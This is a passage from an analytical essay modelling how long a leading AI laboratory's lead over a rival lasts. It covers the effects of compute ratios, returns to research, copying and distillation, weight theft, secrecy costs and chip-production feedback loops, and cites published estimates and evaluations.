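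Suppose both projects grow at this rate and the leader always has twice the laggard's compute. In suitable units, the leader's total effort after t months is 2^(t/12) − 1. The calculation is:

1. The leader finishes after 18 months, having supplied 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.83 units of effort.
2. The laggard's effort comes in 1.41 times as slowly on every date, so it finishes when 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.41 × 1.83 = 2.59.
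3. It follows that 2^(t/12) = 3.59, and t is 22.1 months.

The lag is 4.1 months instead of 7.5 because the laggard does its last few months of research with more chips than it ever had while the leader was still working, so it gets more done in each of those months. Gan gets the same 22.1 months for a single laboratory that halves its own research compute, which is an equivalent problem.

Growing compute also changes the effect of a head start, moving leads shorter or longer than six months towards six months. The laggard finishes when 2^(t/12) equals 2^(d/12) + 2.59, where d is again its initial delay. A laggard that starts three months late finishes 5 months after the leader, one that starts six months late finishes exactly 6 months after, and one that starts twelve months late finishes 8.4 months after.

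Compute doubles every six months. On any date, the laggard has the compute the leader had six months earlier, so it can follow the leader's path six months behind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calls this the replay identity and applies it to a laboratory that starts a year late. Because compute quadruples in a year, that laboratory needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to reproduce the whole path.

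In general, the long-run lead equals the time compute takes to grow by the ratio between the two projects' compute, as in the model that Whitfill and colleagues fitted to OpenAI. The elasticity affects only how quickly the lead approaches that figure. The table shows both effects for a twofold compute lead and a leader that takes 18 months.

| Growth of both projects' compute | Lag in months, elasticity 0.5 | Lag in months, elasticity 0.8 | Lag after a very long stretch |
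|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 13.3 | no limit |
| Doubles every 12 months | 5.4 | 7.6 | 12 months |
| Doubles every 6 months | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6 months |

The dispute about the elasticity therefore matters much more if compute is fixed than if it grows quickly. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8 adds almost six months to the lead with fixed compute, but only one month if compute doubles every six months.

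The long-run rule can also be used to check claims about leads. If compute doubles every six months, the AI Futures Project's ratio of 1.5 to 2 gives a lead of 3.5 to 6 months, close to the three to six months by which China trails in its scenario. Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months would need a ratio between 4 and 16. Both results ignore copying and assume a constant ratio. If the leader's compute grows faster than the laggard's, the lead in months keeps growing.

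Fixed compute is the better approximation for a very fast explosion, because laboratories can't install many chips in a few months. But the lead is short under either assumption. If the explosion takes the leader six months, a twofold compute lead at an elasticity of 0.5 puts the follower 2.5 months behind with fixed compute and 2 months behind with growing compute.

### Returns to research

How long the stretch of faster progress lasts depends on whether each improvement helps produce the next. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain this with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers. A project begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling takes more papers, because the easy ideas have already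 been used.

Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last: 2, then 6, then 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress keeps speeding up, and the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months.

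In the model, a laggard with half the chips runs half as many researchers and takes twice as long to complete each doubling. The table shows the month in which each project finishes each doubling, assuming both start together and add no chips.

| Doubling | Leader, explosion | Laggard, explosion | Leader, fizzle | Laggard, fizzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 3.5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
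| Third | 4.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Fourth | 5.5 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 32.5 |

After four doublings, the leader is 5.4 months ahead in the explosion and more than 16 months ahead in the fizzle. An explosion shortens the lead in months because both the leader and the laggard need less time to make the same progress, and in this example the lead can never exceed eight months. But the explosion widens the gap in capability. As the leader approaches month 8 in the explosion, its efficiency grows without limit, while the laggard has completed two doublings. In the fizzle, the leader at month 9.5 has completed three doublings and the laggard almost two.

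Economists summarise the two forces in one number, the returns to research, usually written r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software adds enough research labour to make the next doubling faster, so progress accelerates on fixed hardware. This is the condition for a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows. In Forethought's formula, r is λα divided by β, which weighs the gain from extra labour against the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

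Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, so the second takes 19 days and the fifth takes less than five days.

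The evidence comes from areas of computing where researchers have measured both efficiency and the number of people working on it. Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Four of the five are above 1, but the image-recognition estimate has a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and none of the five covers language models. The count of researchers also leaves out the extra chips they gained over the same years, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with fixed hardware.

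Forethought later simulated the whole process with a median r of 1.2, after an initial jump that makes software progress about eight times as fast. It estimates a 60 per cent chance, roughly, that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. While progress runs at three times the recent pace, a four-month lead is worth a year of ordinary progress, and at ten times the pace it is worth more than three years. Forethought warns that much of the input is guesswork.

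### Two conditions for an explosion

Counting every improvement as extra researchers implies that a large enough crowd of weak researchers would equal one brilliant researcher, which seems wrong for AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI does per chip on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all.

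An intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that people must still do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves quickly, the project spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any researchers.

The paper estimates each return by comparing progress with the growth of research staff. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, the paper uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs a person, which gives a return of 3.45. Both estimates exceed 1, but their intervals include values below 1, running from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

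Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, though the paper says this share is not a probability. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of it differ tenfold. The simulations leave out experiment compute, so they cannot be used to answer the bottleneck objection.

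In a race between two projects, these estimates bear on T, the length of the stretch, and on how much capability the projects gain each month, but not on the speed ratio. Someone who expects r to stay below 1 should expect a smaller capability gap than someone who expects an explosion, and may well expect a longer lead in months.

### What happens when the stretch ends

A software explosion must eventually stop, because no algorithm can get unlimited results from a fixed number of chips. Forethought estimates that when AI first automates research, software will be 6 to 16 years of progress, at recent rates, from its limit. It bases this on a comparison between AI training and human learning. The first AI that can do the work might take about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and better data and learning methods could improve on the brain. In the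 simulations, r falls steadily as software improves, so progress begins to slow well before the limit.

Once the leader reaches that limit, faster research can no longer put it further ahead, and the laggard gets to the same software some months later. The leader's only remaining advantage is then its extra chips. If both projects' compute doubles every six months, a laggard with half the leader's chips reaches the leader's current effective compute in six months, however large the explosion was.

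A limit close to the starting point would make the lead small. If the leader completes the explosion in four months and the speed ratio is 1.7, the laggard finishes less than three months later. A distant limit gives the leader more time at the faster pace, but a high r shortens that time.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula uses the same elasticity throughout, but automation raises the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8, using Forethought's values. This is because chips then supply the research labour as well as the compute for experiments.

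This change is gradual, because AI takes over tasks a few at a time. The formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how steep it could be. In a laboratory whose AIs supply ten times as much labour as its people, 1 per cent more chips for running them adds about 0.19 per cent to research labour if the AIs can do half of the research tasks, and about 0.89 per cent if they can do nine-tenths. These figures use the paper's value for how well tasks substitute for one another and leave out any penalty for parallel work.

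When the elasticity changes, each part of the stretch adds to the lag the leader's time in that part multiplied by (s − 1), where s is the speed ratio for that part. Suppose the leader has twice the compute, and both projects' compute is fixed. If the leader spends 15 months at an elasticity of 0.5 and 3 months at 0.8, the lag is 15 × 0.41 + 3 × 0.74, or 8.4 months. If it spends 3 months at 0.5 and 15 at 0.8, the lag is 12.4 months.

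Acceleration therefore does affect the lead when the elasticity varies. A leader that moves quickly through the automated part of the stretch spends little time in the phase where its extra chips help most. The 13.3 months in the table above is thus an overestimate for a scenario like Gan's, where half of the progress takes three months.

Automation also temporarily widens the gap in pace. Suppose the leader automates its research first and becomes eight times as fast as before, which is Forethought's median. If it was 1.41 times as fast as the laggard, it is now more than 11 times as fast. When the laggard reaches the same capability, its research speeds up about 6.5-fold, and the ratio settles at 1.74. Projecting the elevenfold ratio forward would therefore overstate how far the laggard will fall behind, because most of that ratio comes from the leader automating first.

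The calculation also assumes that the laggard has the same research productivity as the leader at each level of capability. A project with better managers or more inventive people would have a higher φ, so W would no longer cancel. If the laggard were 20 per cent more productive throughout, a speed ratio of 1.41 would fall to 1.18, and the 7.5-month lag would shrink to 3.2 months.

Real progress is also less smooth than F implies. Eth and Davidson point out that training each new generation of AI could take months, though better algorithms could shorten the runs. Near a release, either project may look further ahead or behind than its underlying pace would suggest.

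### Can a small lead become insurmountable?

Some writers think that the first project to automate research cannot be caught. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces this view through statements by people in the field. On this view, once AI does the research, the pace of progress depends only on how good each project's AI is. A project with better AI improves it faster, so its lead grows at an increasing rate, and even a small initial lead becomes impossible to close.

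Anthropic told investors in a pitch that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essays on AI and national security have influenced policy discussion in Washington, wrote that a lead of only months could be decisive, because those months could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and substantially superhuman AI.

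The argument is right about the gap in capability but wrong if applied to time, as with Anna's and Ben's savings accounts. If two projects have the same compute and research productivity, the one that starts three months later reaches every milestone three months after the other, or somewhat less if compute is growing.

A lead can still become permanent, but only if something else happens during those months. The leader might use its better AI to get more chips, stay faster for so long that a steady speed advantage adds up to years, or stop its rival by force. Amadori and colleagues describe the use of force. In the view they survey, superintelligent AI gives its owner overwhelming military superiority, which the owner uses to shut down other AI programmes. This view depends on what a few months of superior AI can do in war. Aschenbrenner's version is more careful because it rests on the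 size of the capability gap and doesn't claim that the calendar gap grows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would let a nation completely dominate the others. If it did not, they add, the others might catch up in time, and the winner could not dominate all of them together. They grant that an intelligence explosion, if one happened, would support the idea that powerful AI gives a decisive advantage. The two sides mostly disagree about military effects, and a model of research speed cannot settle that disagreement.

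Market evidence so far counts against the investor pitch. In July 2026 Moonshot's model rivalled leading American models on key benchmarks, although it did far worse on TasteVal. This is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion, because no laboratory had yet automated its research when these models appeared.

### When a lead fades

A leader loses its lead if it stops or slows down, whether because it has reached a ceiling or because it wants time for safety work. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) separates three quantities that people often call "the lead". The capability gap is the distance between the two projects on the index. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. The catch-up time is how long the leader could halt before the laggard caught up.

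When compute is growing, a laggard can catch up in less time than it is behind. A laggard that has the same compute as the leader but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to reach a halted leader, because it does the same research with more chips than the leader had. The catch-up time shrinks as the halt gets longer. In the same model, if both projects pause for a year and the laggard then secretly resumes, it catches up in 2.4 months. After a two-year pause it needs only 1.2 months, even though the capability gap has not changed.

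For a laggard with less compute, Gan starts from estimates by the AI Futures Project, which puts America's lead over its closest rival at four to eight months but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing. Catching up takes longer than the lag here, unlike in the previous example, because the laggard relies on copying. In Gan's calibration, it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's advances, and this source runs out as it closes the gap, leaving it with its own slower research. Even so, its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a mutual pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

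## How the laggard obtains the leader's advances

Laggards get some of the leader's discoveries by reading, hiring, copying and sometimes stealing, but the lag formula treats them as if they had to make every discovery themselves. The time this saves depends on what they obtain, because a method, a finished model and a large collection of a model's answers each replace a different part of the work.

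### Papers, people and stolen files

The laggard can learn methods from published papers. Leading companies don't publish their best methods, but the AI Futures Project points out that a rival can also learn a lot by reading a model card (the document in which a company describes a new model) or by talking to the model.

A rival can sometimes reproduce an advance knowing little more than that it works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their program scored 80 on one accuracy measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and took about half as much compute to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. After OpenAI announced o1, several laboratories built reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch AI reports hearsay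 that Anthropic needed only two weeks, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

Researchers who change employers bring know-how that papers leave out. According to the AI Futures Project, companies lure away their competitors' top researchers with higher salaries and then question them about technical secrets. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that confidentiality agreements may stop researchers from disclosing specific information but can't stop them from using their general expertise in the next job. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with less compute, but others move to the laboratories with the most chips and the highest pay, so the leader gains know-how too.

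An intruder can take code, results and plans without waiting for anyone to change jobs. Abiri cites a 2023 breach at OpenAI that exposed internal details of its AI development.

The most valuable thing a laggard can steal is the leader's finished model, a file containing its parameters, or weights. A thief who copies the file immediately gets the model's whole capability without paying to train it. But the file doesn't include the method the leader used to make the weights, so the thief still has to work out how to build the next model.

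In *AI 2027*, China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but stays three to six months behind. The lag formula shows how this could happen. Suppose a theft brings the laggard level with the leader six months before the leader completes the explosion. With half the leader's chips and an elasticity of 0.8, the laggard takes 1.74 times as long to do the remaining research, so it finishes 4.4 months after the leader. If the theft comes one month before the end, the laggard finishes about three weeks after the leader. Security therefore matters most late in the race, when the leader also has its most valuable model.

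Developers of open-weight models release their weights to everyone. Leading American developers rarely do this with their best models. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 5 August 2025 and its closed flagship, GPT-5, two days later. The open model scored about 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5 scored 150. A rival who downloaded the open model learned something about OpenAI's methods but still didn't have its best model.

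### Distillation

A laggard can also learn from a model that it can use but not download. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This avoids much of the work of producing good training examples. The method is often called distillation, though strictly that term means training on the probabilities that the stronger model assigns to every possible output. A customer usually sees only the final text, which contains less information.

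Distillation uses little text by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones using about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with about a fifth as many scored 49.1 per cent. Distilled models kept more of R1's ability at mathematics. On one mathematics benchmark, the smaller of these two scored 92.8 per cent and R1 scored 97.3 per cent.

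Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a company reach broad capabilities close to the frontier with several times less compute. The evidence is patchy. On one mathematics benchmark the saving is more than a hundredfold, but companies that distil may tune their models for particular tests, and distilled models often know fewer facts. Distillation also can't replace all of the leader's training, because reasoning models learn largely by trial and error on many kinds of task. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues that a laboratory has to do that training itself.

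A several-fold saving in compute would explain much of why Chinese models trail by only seven months on average, the lag expected from a 2.2-fold compute gap. If the gap is really tenfold, copying of all kinds would have to be worth about 4.5 times the compute to make up the difference. The short lag is consistent with Epoch AI's guess, but it would fit equally well if Chinese researchers were very good or if China had more chips than outsiders have counted.

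### What the accusations establish

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access rules and collect the outputs of American models. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, according to Epoch AI. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens each, these would come to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used with R1. Google has made a similar complaint. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts, which would come to only about 1 billion tokens at the same length per exchange.

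Companies can see what each account sends to their models, so Anthropic and Google are well placed to detect distillation. Outsiders can't check their figures without the same records, and both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse. Anthropic cites some support from the Chinese side. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese laboratories the cost of building their own data, and an article in a state-owned outlet described it as a "back door" they depend on.

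Researchers have also looked for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs by comparing the words and phrases that each overuses. By this measure, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how reliable the method is, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

The practice is therefore probably common, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives a simpler explanation for one strong Chinese model, the great skill of its developer, Z.ai. The group behind Z.ai released its first model in this line in March 2021. Z.ai is also not one of the three companies on Epoch AI's list.

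### How a delay limits the lag

The calculation represents copying as a delay, δ (delta), the number of months between the leader's first use of a method and the laggard's. If every method leaks after δ months, the laggard is never more than δ months behind in algorithms, however many more chips the leader has. It may be closer if its own researchers find a method before it leaks.

Chips don't leak in this way, so the laggard's total lag depends on both gaps. If compute and algorithms each improve at a steady rate, the lag in effective compute is a weighted average:

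lag = (h × c + δ × a) ÷ (c + a)

- h is the hardware lag, or how long ago the leader had the laggard's present compute.
- c is the growth rate of compute.
- a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

The table gives the lag in months, assuming compute doubles every six months and methods leak after three months. The second column uses the long-run rule for projects that do all their own research.

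| Leader's compute ÷ laggard's | No copying | Copying, algorithms improve as fast as compute | Copying, algorithms improve ten times as fast as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

The middle column is closest to recent years, in which Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms. The last column is closer to an intelligence explosion, in which software improves much faster than anyone can install chips. Almost all progress then comes from methods, so the lag shrinks towards δ, and a tenfold compute lead gives little more advantage than a twofold one.

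The same holds if neither project adds any chips. A laggard with half the leader's compute needs algorithms twice as efficient as the leader's to match the leader. If the leader's efficiency doubles every month, the laggard is δ plus one month behind. With a tenth of the compute, it is δ plus 3.3 months behind.

Anthropic forecasts a lead of 12 to 24 months. If algorithms improve ten times as fast as compute, a 12-month lead with the forecast's 11-fold compute advantage would require the leader to keep its methods secret for about 11 months. At the slower recent pace of algorithmic progress, three months of secrecy would be enough, because most of the lead would come from chips.

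δ has a floor. Epoch AI notes that even a company that learned a closed model's secrets on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model with them. Improvements to the later stages of training can spread faster because they don't require training a new model from scratch. The floor applies only to methods that leak and that work with the laggard's chips. Some of the most valuable methods save less in smaller training runs.

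### How far behind the followers are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take the best open-weight model on a given day and find when the closed frontier was last at that level. Using its capabilities index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. It had found a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. When it required a higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average gap of 8 points suggests an even longer lag, since it was about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

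Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of this difference may arise because testers who run open models through outside providers sometimes get a degraded version.

Governments have also run tests, mostly of hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks that the model has to break into step by step. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI treats the network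 result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

A model's estimated lag can depend on the test. AISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro comparable on the short tasks to a closed model released five months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro on a broader suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

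AISI also warned that its result did not cover the jump in hacking ability in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later evidence suggests that open models had trouble following. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. GLM-5.2 had completed 11. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind on the organisation's index of hacking ability.

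The estimates mostly fall between four and eight months, with no clear trend towards zero. They all measure the calendar lag, not the catch-up time.

### What it costs to catch up

No published study compares the resources a leader used to reach a capability first with those a follower used to reach it later. The nearest evidence is the training compute of similar models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 150 scored by GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many.

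General progress in algorithms explains part of the difference. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the five and a half months between the two releases account for a factor of about three. Copying, Moonshot's own ideas, the slightly lower score and errors in the estimates must account for the remaining factor of nearly four. Neither training figure includes experiments.

A follower can also run a matched capability more cheaply. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. These are list prices, so the gaps may reflect profit margins more than compute use. But if a follower's model does need much less compute to run, the follower can run more automated researchers on its chips, partly offsetting its chip shortage.

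### Do leads erode faster than expected?

Abiri, a law professor, argues that governments are giving up AI regulation for a lead that won't last. He points to rapid gains in efficiency, open releases, security breaches and researchers who change jobs. The cost of training a GPT-3-level model fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. On a public site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

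These percentages exaggerate the convergence. When the best models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks even if one model is still months behind. Measured in time, the lag has hardly changed. Abiri's data also end in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 had made the gap look unusually small. His claim that leads last months rather than years is better supported, and later measurements agree with it. By August 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue.

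Defenders of the compute argument can accept most of this, because a lead of several months may be all that matters in a fast explosion. They mainly reply that copied methods still take chips to use. A laggard with the leader's recipe but fewer chips trains a smaller model, tests fewer variations and runs fewer copies. Anthropic adds that distillation itself takes a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would also make copying harder.

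Epoch AI considered whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying them or distilling the leaders' models. It concluded that the three together probably don't make up for the difference, although it could not rule this out. Copying helps both sides, since the leaders also read Chinese papers and study open models. Distillation favours the laggard more clearly, because the leader has less to learn from a weaker model. The gap between projects in *AI 2027* is only 1.5- to 2-fold, so a method that cut the compute needed several-fold would be enough to cancel the leader's advantage in training, as long as the leader kept selling access to its best model.

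The leader may stop selling access to its best model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and Dean expects the leading company to keep its best models for its own use in 2027. Laggards can't distil a model they can't access. They also couldn't use it as a tool for their own AI research, as Anthropic says Chinese laboratories do with American models, and they would lose the use of the leader's chips that comes with renting its model.

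Published estimates of how far rivals trail the leader are too low when the leader withholds its models. If it uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, a rival that matches the model four months after release is eight months behind in the AI used for research. Even while the leader withholds a model, staff who change jobs and spies who get into its network can pass its methods to rivals.

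### What secrecy costs the leader

Secrecy slows the project that imposes it. The AI Futures Project describes an extreme case in which a government moves researchers to a secure military base and bans their phones, and expects that many would quit. Milder rules also slow research, because researchers who can't see each other's work repeat it, and checks on access take time. A company that withholds its best model also loses revenue that would have paid for more chips.

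The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much a leader can slow down and still finish first. In the example where the leader needs 18 months, a laggard with half the chips needs about 25.5 months on its own. If all progress comes from methods and they leak after three months, the laggard finishes three months after the leader, because copying is faster than its own research.

If the leader gives up some speed to stop every leak, the laggard has to rely on its own research and finishes at 25.5 months, however much the leader slows down. The table shows the leader's remaining lead.

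| Leader's loss of speed | Leader finishes after (months) | Lead (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 7.5 |
| 10 per cent | 20 | 5.5 |
| 20 per cent | 22.5 | 3 |
| 25 per cent | 24 | 1.5 |

If perfect secrecy slows the leader by 20 per cent, its lead is no larger than it was with leaks, and it finishes four and a half months later. Any greater slowdown shrinks the lead. Real security would stop only some of the leaks, so a slowdown of less than 20 per cent would be enough to cancel its benefit. Protecting methods would also help the leader less if they took longer than three months to leak without protection.

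Secrecy matters more to a leader with a larger compute lead. If the leader has ten times the chips, a laggard without access to its methods would take 57 months at the same elasticity. A leader with only 1.5 times the chips would finish four months ahead of a laggard working alone, so secrecy could add at most one month to its lead.

Automation may make secrecy easier to maintain, because a project can't lose copies of a model to resignations over phone bans or to rivals' job offers. But as these copies take over the work, more of the project's research ability is in a single set of weights, which a thief could copy all at once.

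## Whether automated research widens the lead in chips

The estimates so far treat the ratio between the two projects' chips as fixed. Automated research might change that ratio, because an AI that can improve algorithms could also design better chips or help run the factories that make them. These gains would take longer to arrive than new algorithms, but they would be harder for a rival to copy, since a stolen chip design is useless without a factory that can make it.

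### Three loops and their delays

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and data. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML, so the same factories (fabs) make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running fabs, and so make more chips.

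| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model, less for later changes | 50 per cent | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and print new chips | 65 per cent | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80 per cent | 100,000-fold, using energy on Earth |

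Davidson and colleagues call these estimates very rough and leave out regulation and conflict. The 65 per cent is based on the history of hardware, in which each doubling of research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computing performance per dollar. That ratio would fall if AI supplied only the thinking and not the laboratory equipment, but it could fall a long way and still be above one. The 80 per cent is based on the simpler idea that if robots can build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much.

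The middle delay includes the time to start printing a new design and the time to print enough chips to raise a project's total compute substantially. A fab can start printing within weeks of tape-out, when designers send it the finished plans. The second part takes longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that the industry needs about a year to print as many chips as already exist. If a project's stock of chips doubles every year, and all its new chips are twice as good from today, then after six months it has 1.3 times the compute it would have had with the old design, and after a year 1.5 times. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer still, because somebody has to build and install the new machines before they print anything.

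Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first. Chip research comes later because much of its knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside companies that don't build AI, which leaves little data to train on. Checking an idea also takes a physical experiment. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots. They also expect the delays to shorten as AI improves, so delays during an intelligence explosion may be shorter than today's.

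### Why steady growth in chips cannot cause an explosion

Chips are already multiplying quickly, and it is tempting to count this as a further reason to expect an explosion. The arithmetic does not support that. Effective compute is chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates add:

doublings of effective compute a year = doublings of algorithmic efficiency a year + doublings of chips a year

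If algorithmic efficiency doubles twice a year and chips double once, effective compute keeps doubling three times a year. An intelligence explosion requires that rate to rise. If software goes from two doublings a year to four and then eight, the total goes from three to five to nine. Chips still add one doubling a year, so they contribute nothing to the acceleration.

Chips also speed up the research that improves software, but steady growth in chips eventually produces only steady progress. In Forethought's formula, suppose the compute elasticity is 0.8 and returns to research are 0.6 (a β of 0.5, with labour's value λα at 0.3), which is too low for a software explosion. Each doubling of chips then makes research 2^0.8 times as fast, while each doubling of algorithmic efficiency slows it by a factor of 2^0.2, because the harder ideas outweigh the extra labour. If chips double every year,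 the two effects balance when algorithmic efficiency doubles four times a year. This 16-fold annual improvement is far above the recent rate, but the pace stays constant. With a fixed number of chips, the same software research would gradually slow down.

If the returns are above 1, software accelerates even without new chips. More chips then bring the explosion forward but do not determine whether it happens. Chips could determine that only if their own growth accelerated, with each doubling of the stock helping the next one come sooner. This could happen through the chip-technology loop or the chip-production loop. At today's delays, one turn of the faster loop takes about a year. The AI Futures Project allows the leader 18 months for the whole stretch, which is time for little more than one turn.

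Chip growth that both projects share does not change the lead in months, so automation widens that lead only if it makes the leader's chips improve or multiply faster than the laggard's.

### Five million extra chips in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, automated research improves chips very little. Dean expects the average chip made in 2027 to have 2.4 times the performance of an H100 per unit of silicon area, compared with 2.2 times if AI did not help to design it. He forecasts that the industry will make enough silicon that year for 25 million H100-sized chips, so AI's help with design raises output from about 55 million to 60 million H100e. The extra 5 million H100e is 5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of the year.

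Dean forecasts a small effect because each further gain in chip efficiency is harder to get and because he expects companies to use their automated researchers mostly on other work. Most of the effect comes from chips specialised for inference. These would help the leader run more copies of its automated researchers, but in his forecast compute for experiments is scarcer than researchers.

Manufacturing also limits the total. Making an AI chip requires joining the processor to stacks of fast memory, and Dean expects both the capacity for this step (advanced packaging) and the supply of memory to grow about 1.65-fold a year. After 2027, he expects the supply of silicon wafers, the discs on which factories print chips, to slow growth to about 1.25-fold a year. A better design gets more computing out of each package but does not increase the number of packages.

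Specialised chips already exist, and people led the work on them. In April 2026 Google split its TPU line of AI chips into one chip for training and one for inference, according to The Insider's *Google выпустила два новых чипа для ИИ* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The inference chip offers 80 per cent more performance for its price than the previous generation. The training chip offers nearly three times as much, so specialisation has so far helped chips for training and experiments at least as much as chips for running automated researchers.

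### What AI has done in chip design

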